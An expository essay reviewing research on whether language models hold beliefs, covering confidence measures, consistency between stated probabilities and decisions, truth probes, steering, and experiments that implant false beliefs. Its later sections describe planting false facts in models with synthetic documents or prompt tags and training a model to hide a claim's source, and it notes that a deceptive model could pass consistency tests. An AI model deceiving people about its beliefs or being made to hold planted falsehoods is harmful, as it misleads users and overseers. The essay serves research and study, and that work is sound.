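Researchers usually estimate a model's confidence in a claim, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, in one of three ways. They can ask the model how confident it is and record its answer, such as "95%". They can ask who directed the film in 100 separate conversations and count how often the answer is Fincher. Or they can ask whether the claim is true or false and look up the probability the model assigns to the token "True". Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably measures a model's credence, even if models have credences.

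### Asking and counting

A program draws each token at random, so a model that says it is "95%" sure might say 80% on another try. Keeling and Street note that people's reports vary too. Someone who is about 95% sure may say 93% one day and 97% the next. One could ask the model many times and see where the answers cluster, but this is a form of counting, which has its own difficulties.

If a model names Fincher 95 times out of 100, counting suggests that it is about 95% confident. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, counting suggests 40%. But these counts depend on the temperature, T, a setting that evens out the token probabilities when high and favours the most likely tokens when low.

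Suppose each name is a single token and the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. To find the probabilities at another temperature T, we raise each one to the power 1/T and divide each result by their sum. At a temperature of 0.5 we square them, which gives 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625. Their sum is 0.345, so Fincher's probability is now 0.16/0.345, or about 0.46.

| Temperature | Fincher | Coppola | Tarantino |
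|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

So a researcher who counts answers could put the model's confidence at 37% or 62%, even though its weights are the same. Another common setting, called top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. At a temperature of 1, a threshold of 0.5 would exclude Tarantino, and a threshold of 0.3 would leave only Fincher, so all 100 answers would be Fincher.

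Keeling and Street suggest getting round this by using a temperature of 1, as developers typically do in training, and letting any token be sampled. Their remaining, more serious objection is that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's credence even at these settings. If Ann thinks rain is 70% likely and Bob keeps asking her whether it will rain, she will probably say yes every time rather than seven times out of ten. And a model may name a different Fincher film each time someone asks for one without having any doubt that he directed them all.

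### From tokens to propositions

Reading the token probabilities directly avoids the randomness of sampling an answer, but a credence is in a proposition, so someone has to decide which tokens count towards it. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.10 and "probably" 0.15, and the remaining 0.10 goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle".

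The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes", 0.55, as the model's credence that Fincher directed Fight Club. This ignores "yes", which means the same thing. Adding the two gives 0.65, but the same rule gives a credence of 0.10 that Fincher did not direct the film, and the two credences don't add up to 1. Dividing 0.65 by 0.75, the total for all the affirmative and negative tokens, gives 0.87. Keeling and Street reject this too, because it leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. It is hard to see how to combine that token's probability, 0.15, with the degree of confidence the word expresses. The probabilities also change if the question becomes "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so any rule would have to favour one wording or combine them all.

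These are good arguments against defining a model's credence as any one of the three numbers. For similar reasons, Carnap gave up defining belief as a disposition to assent, but he still counted assent as evidence. Researchers can likewise treat each number as an imperfect measurement and check whether many such measurements agree.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, which has only 4 billion weights, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They supposed that a model has some degree of belief, z, in each case it considers, and that every answer reflects z imperfectly. They prepared 500 cases in each of three domains, with one uncertain question per case:

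- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease? The model saw a profile from a US health survey, with details such as age, weight and smoking.
- Is this player a werewolf? The model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them secretly has that role.
- Did people in Condition A of this social science experiment have a higher average outcome than people in Condition B? The model read what the participants saw.

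Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs for each case and let the model reason before every answer. Three of the prompts asked how likely something was. The model had to give a number between 0 and 1, choose one of five ranges, and choose a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". The other 13 prompts asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the remaining 12 presented the decision in three ways at each of four levels. At the 20% level, the model had to

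- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%,
- decide whether to screen if missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one, or
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Someone with a credence of p expects to gain 4p − (1 − p) points from the bet, which is positive when p is above 1/5. Anyone who cares only about expected results should therefore give the same answer in all three framings. The other levels were 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

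Smolin and Wilder then needed a rule connecting z to each decision. They used

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0.

Here a_j = 1 means the model says yes to prompt j. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) equals −α_j/β_j. That value of z is its threshold for the decision, and β_j measures how sharply its behaviour changes around the threshold. If the threshold for the bet is 0.2 and β_j is 2, the model accepts the bet with a probability of 0.16 when z is 0.1, 0.50 when z is 0.2, and 0.88 when z is 0.4. For the prompt that asks for a number, they assumed that the model's figures vary around z, which puts z on the scale of a probability.

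Each case has a single value of z for all 16 prompts, and each prompt has its own α_j and β_j, which are the same for every case in the domain. Smolin and Wilder estimated α_j and β_j from one group of cases. For each new case, they then inferred z from some of the model's answers and predicted the answers they had withheld. Bob could do much the same with Ann. He would learn from her past behaviour how much she minds getting wet, infer from the washing that she expects rain, and then predict whether she takes her umbrella.

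### How the hypothesis could fail

If the rule connecting z to the answers could take any form, the hypothesis that all the answers depend on one number would rule out almost nothing. We could write a model's 13 decisions about a patient as digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and join them into a single number, such as 0.0110100111010. If each decision depended on its own digit, the hypothesis would fit any behaviour.

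Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring the responses to be monotone, meaning that a higher z must make "yes" more likely on every decision. Suppose a model recommends screening patients whose risk it puts at 5% or 60%, but not those at 30%. A curve that falls and then rises could predict these recommendations very well, but a belief that the patients are ill would be a strange explanation for them. A curve that can only rise can't fit the pattern, so it would predict poorly. It would also predict poorly if the model would rather bet on patient A than on patient B, but would rather screen B than A. Apart from some noise, the model has to rank the patients in the same order for every decision.

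Decision theory also justifies the requirement. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that the requirement holds for a large class of agents that only roughly maximise expected utility, whatever they want. If screening brings a gain of g when the patient is ill and a loss of l when the patient is healthy, its expected advantage is pg − (1 − p)l, which increases with p. An agent that tends to choose what it expects to be better will therefore screen more often as p rises. This meets Heyes and Dickinson's demand that anyone who explains behaviour by belief should specify when such an explanation would be unacceptable.

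The rule could still be too simple. If a model's decisions depended on two separate things, such as how likely a disease is and how alarming the profile sounds, adding a second hidden number should improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder tried this, and also tried more flexible curves, but neither change made a noticeable difference.

### Strong models and weak models

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They inferred z from the three likelihood questions to predict the decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The strongest models came close to switching from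 no to yes at a single threshold as z rose. Weaker models scored much lower, because their decisions shifted in the right direction only slightly and with a lot of noise.

A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question that played no part in the estimates. For this, Smolin and Wilder gave all the framings the same α and β:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ_j)],

where τ_j is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as 0.2 for the bet above. They could then estimate α and β from two framings and predict decisions in the third, or estimate them from two domains and predict decisions in the third. They also changed the framing and the domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably. Someone who has watched a strong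 model decide which patients to screen can thus predict fairly well how it will bet on werewolves, but would have to study a weak model again in each new setting.

A single stated probability was a good measurement of z in strong models. Smolin and Wilder compared how well they could predict an answer from that probability alone and from all the other answers together. In the best models, the stated probability gave more than 90% of the improvement over guessing. For example, if guessing gave a concordance of 0.50 and all the other answers gave 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. So the randomness that worries Keeling and Street has little effect on the measurement in strong models, although the stated probability was a much poorer guide to z in weak ones.

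Weak models also had different thresholds in framings that should have been equivalent, and often needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to those in its instructions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but that these may not be probabilities. Such a model might reliably treat one patient as a greater risk than another without being able to express this as a number and apply a rule to it.

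Finally, they asked how much a belief belongs to a model's weights and how much to a single instance. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each domain and had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about every case. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. Which piece of reasoning an answer followed typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a case. For example, a model may call a player a likely werewolf because its reasoning happened to mention the player's evasive reply, but it would have given a lower probability if the reasoning had begun differently.

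In a related test, predictions were better than guesses even when the evidence came from a different piece of reasoning about the same case, but they generally improved when it came from the same piece. Instances of one model therefore start with similar degrees of belief, but these can diverge as the instances reason, so asking a particular instance helps to predict what it will do.

### Betting against a stated belief

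Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They used the three methods that Keeling and Street discuss, though not all three in every experiment, to measure the confidence of seven models, and compared it with what the models did.

In one experiment, researchers used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. After measuring a model's confidence, they gave it an imaginary $100, told it the market's odds and asked it to bet. A model should bet on "yes" if its confidence in "yes" is higher than the odds imply. No model bet on the side its own confidence favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time. All but one of the models bet on the right side when the question was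 about a fair coin, so most of them understood how to bet.

A model could reasonably revise its estimate after seeing the market's odds, but this doesn't easily explain the reversals. If a model thinks an event is 70% likely and learns that the market says 45%, it might settle on 60%, which is still above the market's figure and so still a reason to bet on "yes". Random variation is a better explanation when the model's estimate is close to the market's, because a fresh estimate could easily fall on the other side of the market's figure.

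Pal and colleagues also gave the models 400 trivia questions and a search tool to use if they were unsure. The models generally searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was far from perfect, and some combinations of model and measure showed none. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should back down more often when it is less sure of its answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfectly consistent, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Across the experiments, calibration and consistency were only weakly correlated, at 0.17 on average.

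They offer two explanations and think both may be partly right. Their measures may not capture the confidence that the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence to capture. One of their results favours the first explanation. They asked each model to maximise its expected money in one version of the betting task and the logarithm of its money in another, and the directions of its bets in the two versions correlated at about 0.9. A model with no settled view of a question would be unlikely to keep betting on the same side of it, so something fairly stable seems to have guided the bets, even though the measures of confidence often favoured the other side.

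*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that can decline to answer. Their stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when mistakes carried heavy penalties and a policy based on that confidence would have led them to abstain. Such a model may have a reasonable degree of belief but a bad threshold for answering, much as someone who knows a road is icy may still drive too fast.

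### What a stated probability leaves out

Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions reveal anything about the facts that its stated probabilities don't. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, then gave it the same details in a separate conversation and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a probability of 30% and diagnoses 20 of them. If the 30% reflects all the model's information about whether they have the condition, those 20 should have it no more often than the other 80. If they have it more often, the model must have based its decisions on information that wasn't reflected in the probability it stated.

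All the models failed this test in all four medical tasks. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The stated probability was therefore a slightly incomplete summary for the stronger models and a poor one for Llama. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of this test on z, which draws on all 16 answers, and found that highly capable models' decisions added very little information about the facts beyond what z contained.

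A model that gave random numbers and made random decisions would pass this test, because its decisions would contain no information about who was ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore also tested whether decisions shift towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Six more were compatible with a weaker requirement, that decisions never shift away from diagnosis as the probability rises. Llama violated even that when it diagnosed children with fever.

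Without assumptions about the model's goals, such an experiment can show only whether the model meets these two conditions. If it meets both, its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent that really holds the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues call this "closer to failing to falsify the belief report than to proving" it, and point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also meet both conditions.

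### Updating on new evidence

A model could give consistent answers about a patient and still respond badly to a new test result. Suppose it gives the patient a 30% chance of having a disease, and adds that a certain test comes back positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. The test is positive. By Bayes' theorem, the probability should become

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63.

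If the model now gives the patient a 45% chance, its three earlier figures and its new one can't all fit together.

In an earlier version of *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), Pal and colleagues reported that models' updated probabilities could differ from the correct ones by up to 30% on average. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), Chen, Jörke and colleagues compared several methods of getting a model to take evidence into account. Some produced almost exactly the updates that Bayes' theorem requires, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The rules of thumb often worked better than exact calculation on practical tasks.

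Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate. In the example, if 40% of healthy people really test positive, the correct answer is 0.24/0.52, or 46%. A model that said 45% would be nearly right, but its other figures wouldn't explain why. It is then harder to say what the model believes about the test, because its stated figure and its response to the result suggest different answers.

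More recent results depend heavily on whether the model can reason first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' theorem when they answer without reasoning. Models that reasoned first could calculate the correct probabilities exactly in invented protein experiments, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When they could run code, they could also approximate answers that have no exact formula. But the researchers supplied the starting probabilities in those experiments. A model that can apply Bayes' theorem to probabilities it is given may still fail to revise any beliefs of its own when the evidence changes.

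*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in games with hidden information, models' updates follow Bayes' theorem less closely as the game goes on. Smolin and Wilder's experiments do not cover long interactions, because each prompt called for a single answer about a fixed set of facts.

### Do the results conflict?

No model appears in more than one of the three studies that compare beliefs with decisions.

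| Study | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o and 4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small | One measure of confidence with bets, searches and responses to challenges |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | A stated probability with diagnoses and the true condition |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | A number inferred from some answers with the remaining answers |

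Model capability probably explains part of the difference. Pal and colleagues tested older models, and Smolin and Wilder also got poor results from weak ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model in 2025 and still behaved inconsistently, so capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The studies also count different things as failure. Suppose a model says that an event is 60% likely but declines a bet on it that pays 2 to 1. Pal and colleagues would call this inconsistent, since anyone maximising expected money should accept if the event is more than 33% likely. Smolin and Wilder would allow it as long as the model treats other events in the same way, accepting such bets only above, say, 70%. They would infer that the model has an ordinary belief and an unusual threshold for betting. This is reasonable, because many people with clear opinions about the weather also refuse favourable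 bets on it. It makes their test easier to pass, although the versions that use the same α and β for every framing leave much less room for unusual thresholds.

Reasoning may also matter. The model could reason before it bet, but one of Pal and colleagues' measures was the probability of a "T" or "F" that it had to produce at once. If half of the variation in a model's answers can come from the particular reasoning it writes, an instance that has reasoned about a question may well disagree with one that hasn't. The bet would then be weak evidence of what the instance that answered at once believed, as with the two answers about Los Angeles and Reno.

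The findings about Bayes' theorem conflict with Smolin and Wilder's only if having a belief requires obeying the laws of probability. Yamin and colleagues checked one such law, that the probability of a disease must equal a weighted average of its probabilities among, for example, smokers and non-smokers. The models broke it substantially, and those whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities were not consistently better at obeying it. People break the same laws, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. The most plausible reading of all these results is that strong models have stable degrees of belief about the case in front of them, at least in the sense that one number predicts their answers, but revise these degrees of belief imperfectly.

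### Belief, or only "as if"?

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Suppose, for example, that a hospital's risk calculator works out the probability of kidney disease from a patient's age and medical history, then compares it with whatever threshold the user enters. The calculator would pass their kidney tests more easily than any language model, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill.

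An interpretationist would reply that the words "as if" mark no real difference, because having the belief consists in being successfully predicted this way, and the prediction isn't evidence of some further fact about the model. In a blog post, Wilder points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. For it to have a belief, we must be able to predict its behaviour from what a rational agent with that belief would do.

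The interpretationist still has to say whether the calculator has beliefs. One option is to say that it has a belief of a very limited kind, as McCarthy said of the thermostat. A better answer is that we can predict the calculator's output from its formula, so attributing a belief to it adds nothing. We have no such formula for a language model that answers questions about kidney patients, werewolves and social science, and the hypothesis that it has degrees of belief helps us predict its answers. It is still unclear how accurate those predictions must be. A concordance of 0.9 seems high enough and 0.55 seems too low, but interpretationism sets no threshold.

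The predictions also can't determine precisely what the model believes. If we doubled the odds for every z and every threshold, the model would make the same decisions. A credence of 0.20 would become 0.33, and so would a threshold of 0.20. The same problem arose with Ann and Pia, who bet alike on the closure of Ann's firm although their credences differ. Smolin and Wilder choose between the possible credences by assuming that the probabilities a model states are right about z on average. If a model always understated its confidence, they would infer a z that was too low but predict its decisions just as well. Their evidence that a model considers one patient more likely to be ill than another is therefore stronger than their evidence that its credence is 0.20.

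A representationalist would say that the experiments leave out the internal state behind the answers, which matters most, since z is only a number that researchers calculated from those answers. A huge table like Aunt Bertha's machine, with a separate entry for every patient and every prompt, could give the same 16 answers without any state that they all depend on.

Nobody thinks that a language model contains such a table, and the representationalist can accept the results as evidence of a shared state, which would explain why the answers agree. But the answers could also agree because all 16 prompts about a patient contain the same profile. A model could have separate processes for setting probabilities, deciding on screening and judging bets, each of which responds to age and medical history in its own way. Their outputs would rise and fall together because they have the same input. The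 closer the agreement, the less likely this seems, but training on text by people whose estimates and decisions go together might make even separate processes agree closely.

The experiment with pieces of reasoning partly avoids this difficulty, because the profile stayed the same and answers that followed the same reasoning still agreed more closely. But the shared reasoning was a written text, which a representationalist might compare to a note that Ann leaves herself by the door. The note affects what she does later, but it isn't a belief. To show that a model has one internal state behind its stated probability, its bets and its decisions about screening, researchers would have to find that state in its activations, alter it, and see whether all three change together.

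## Can a model's beliefs be found in its internal states?

Researchers can inspect a language model's activations, just as Carnap's investigator could inspect the robot's blueprint, but the activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers. To look for beliefs in them, researchers usually start with a truth probe, a small classifier trained to tell true sentences from false ones using only the activations.

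### How a truth probe works

Researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, run each through the model, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token of the sentence. They train the probe on some sentences and test it on others. The probe's only input is the activations, so if it labels new sentences correctly, the activations must contain information that correlates with their truth.

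Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but suppose a model had only two, x and y. A simple probe computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + by + c))),

and training adjusts a, b and c to make the result high for true sentences and low for false ones. Say that researchers train the probe on the first two sentences below and end up with a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and c = 0.

| Sentence | x | y | P(true) |
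|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | 1 | −2 | 0.23 |

The probe classifies the first two sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. In this imaginary model, x depends on whether the sentence is true, and y on whether it would be true without the word "not". The two always agree in sentences without "not", so nothing in the training data favored x over y. If the researchers train the probe on all four sentences, y no longer helps, and b falls to 0.

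### The first probes

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, in which probes labelled sentences as true or false with high accuracy. The sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the probes on negated sentences and described the results in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Two negated sentences were enough to fix the toy probe, but the real probes still failed after some training on other negated sentences.

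Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a different approach in 2022, which doesn't require anyone to know which sentences are true. They gave the model each question with two answers, such as "Is Los Angeles east of Reno? Yes" and "Is Los Angeles east of Reno? No". If the probe assigns these the probabilities p₊ and p₋, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many questions:

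(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, since exactly one of the two answers is true. The second stops the probe from satisfying the first by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

This method is attractive because it might reveal what a model believes about questions nobody can answer. But a probe that labels every sentence the wrong way round scores just as well, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Herrmann and Levinstein found that these probes were also unreliable with negated sentences. They think this is because other properties besides truth can distinguish a sentence from its negation, such as being believed by most Westerners or being true in some other possible world.

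### True, or widely accepted?

Training a probe on known answers has a similar problem. Researchers can only use sentences whose truth is settled, and almost all the true ones are also accepted by scientists and easy to verify online. So a probe that detects wide acceptance would pass the same tests as one that detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers would like to know what a model thinks about questions such as whether humans have free will, but can't use "humans have free will" to check a probe.

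Adding negations to a set of sentences is easy, but removing every property that correlates with truth is much harder. Researchers can at least test a probe on sentences where truth and popular opinion differ. "Los Angeles is east of Reno" is true, but most people would probably reject it. If a probe gives it a low probability, the model may share the popular mistake, or the probe may be detecting popular opinion. The model's behaviour can help decide between these explanations. If the model correctly directs a driver north-west from Los Angeles to Reno, it is less likely to have the mistaken belief, and the probe is more likely to be detecting popular opinion.

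Researchers may also look for the wrong concept. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give an example from the model trained on lists of Othello moves. Probes for whether a square was black or white produced very different results from probes for whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Similarly, a model might track something close to truth that we have no convenient word for.

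### From one direction to two

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler method to look for truth in a model's activations. They averaged the activations for true statements, did the same for false ones, and took the direction from the false average to the true one. In the toy example, the averages for all four sentences are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so this direction lies along the x-axis. They found a clear direction of this kind in sufficiently large models.

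They also tested whether the models relied on what the probe detected, which matters because a probe might detect something that has no effect on a model's answers. They asked a model whether "Paris is in France" was true or false, moved its activations towards the false side, and checked how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed.

However, Marks and Tegmark found somewhat different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. Bürger and colleagues later proposed that models have two truth directions, one that works for all statements and carries over to new topics, and another that reverses when a statement is negated. The toy model's x and y are a simplified version of these two directions.

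Friedman and Duede think a truth direction that matters only in some cases would make models' minds significantly different from ours. This may be too pessimistic. To work out whether "Rome is not the capital of France" is true, it helps to first work out whether Rome is the capital. The second direction could represent the result of this step rather than a second kind of belief.

### Four criteria for a belief

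An internal state can meet each of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for representing a belief to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs we decode are mostly true on subjects the model should know about | A probe does no better than guessing on simple facts |
| Coherence | The beliefs fit together and don't depend on wording | A probe gives high probabilities both to a sentence and to its negation |
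| Uniformity | The same way of decoding beliefs works across subjects | A probe trained on cities fails on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Changing the state makes no difference to what the model does |

Accuracy plays the same role here as charity does for Davidson. A model might have sensible but false beliefs if its training data were full of lies, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet ought to believe. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore start with simple truths and hope to use the resulting probe to find the model's mistakes later.

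Researchers can test coherence even where they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities assigned to odd and even should add up to 1. Coherence also applies to combined sentences, so a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and".

Use is the hardest criterion to test. If researchers change a model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, they can predict that "is" will become more likely as the next word. But the effects of changing a belief depend on what else is going on in the model, just as the effects of Ann's belief depend on what she wants. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which of three things to take out into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift its representation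 of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

Uniformity differs from the other criteria because Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly for convenience. If a model's beliefs about cities and numbers took entirely different forms, researchers would find them hard to decode, but that would be no reason to say the model has none. According to the factual-hypothesis thesis, whether a model has a belief can't depend on how easily we can find it. A lack of uniformity is therefore better evidence against a single "truth direction" than against belief.

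### Applying the criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four criteria. They trained probes on the output of single attention heads (the "heads" of the title) and on the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens, and the residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer receives and adds to.

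They found strong evidence for accuracy in large models. To test use, they steered the models, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + α × direction.

In the toy example, the direction is (1, 0). Steering with α = −2 changes the activations for "Paris is the capital of France" from (1, 2) to (−1, 2), the same as those for "Paris is not the capital of France". Steering the real models reliably changed what they did afterward.

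The results for coherence were only moderate. This could mean the models' beliefs don't fit together very well, or that the probes measure them imperfectly. If a probe gives 0.8 to a sentence and 0.4 to its negation, the model may be confused, or the probe may be reacting to the word "not". Moderate coherence, like the models' departures from Bayes' theorem, is not a strong reason to deny that they have beliefs.

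For uniformity, they found that probes trained on varied data had truth directions that were consistent across subjects. This is better evidence than a probe that works only for cities, but it doesn't rule out that the probes detect wide acceptance, since sentences on any subject can be widely accepted. Steering doesn't rule this out either, because a model that tends to write what most people accept would change its answers if researchers altered its record of what most people accept.

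Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support the view that models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories of belief, including a minimal functionalism. This seems right if the theory requires only a state that tracks truth reasonably well and affects behaviour. If the theory requires the state to respond to evidence, or to survive a challenge, further experiments are needed.

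### Teaching a model something false

If researchers put a false belief into a model themselves, they know exactly which belief to look for, and they don't have to worry that it coincides with the truth. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 claims, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the correct figure is 350°F) and that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods on the model Llama 3.3 70B:

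- a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible,
- direct edits to the weights that seem to store a fact, and
- training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true.

The researchers then tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models given the claim in a prompt or in documents generally used it, while directly edited models did much worse.

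The differences were larger when the researchers challenged the models. They told a model that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while the models trained on documents usually defended it, except for some of the most absurd claims. One of the trained models used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. This is much like Schwitzgebel's driver, who has read that the bridge is closed but sets off towards it anyway.

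Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on models' activations for general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, both in models trained on documents and in models that had only been prompted. So a truth probe can give the same result for a claim a model will defend and for one it will soon abandon.

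They then ran a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on documents about 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and also tested 20 facts it had already learned. For each of the 60 statements, they trained a probe on the other 59 and checked whether it correctly classified the remaining one as true or false. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

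Slocum and colleagues warn that a state can be distinguishable without being a state of disbelief, so the model may not have known that the detectable claims were false. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and one of the researchers' probes was partly sensitive to how normal a text seemed. Similarly, a brain scan might distinguish what Ann learned at school from what she read in this morning's paper, although she believes both.

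### A prompt that works like training

Training a new model for every false claim is expensive. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to train one model to believe whatever appears in a special tag in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim in the tag, and then tested it on claims it had never seen.

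A response counted as showing belief if it relied on the claim and did not mention the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses met this test, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user objected, the new model gave up the claims more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

This measure is rather strict in one way, because someone who cites a source for a claim can still believe it, as Ann does when she says that it will rain because the forecast said so. A model can also easily pass the test without believing the claim. Sutradhar and Roger later rewarded the model for relying on claims without mentioning their source, and they point out that this may have taught it to stop mentioning the source without changing what it believed.

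They therefore looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations at a middle layer would lead a model to produce. When the original model processed text based on a false claim in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output much more than usual. In the trained model, they were about as rare as for true claims. This suggests that the trained model was not treating the claims as false, which its answers alone could not show. But the lens would also find few such words in a model that didn't evaluate whether the claims were true, so the result is weaker evidence that the trained model represented them as true.

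### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can use a probe only to answer questions they have already thought of. In 2025, Chalmers proposed a more ambitious programme, propositional interpretability, which aims to describe what happens inside an AI system in terms of propositional attitudes. Ideally, researchers would have a running log of what a system believes, wants and intends.

Natural language autoencoders come closest to producing such a log. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a model. The first turns a set of activations, h, into a short English description, z. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training makes the error

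‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible, where R(z) is the reconstruction. The descriptions preserved enough information to account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

A description can be partly false and still allow a good reconstruction of the state it describes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the state. If so, the reconstruction would be just as good even if the second part were false or missing.

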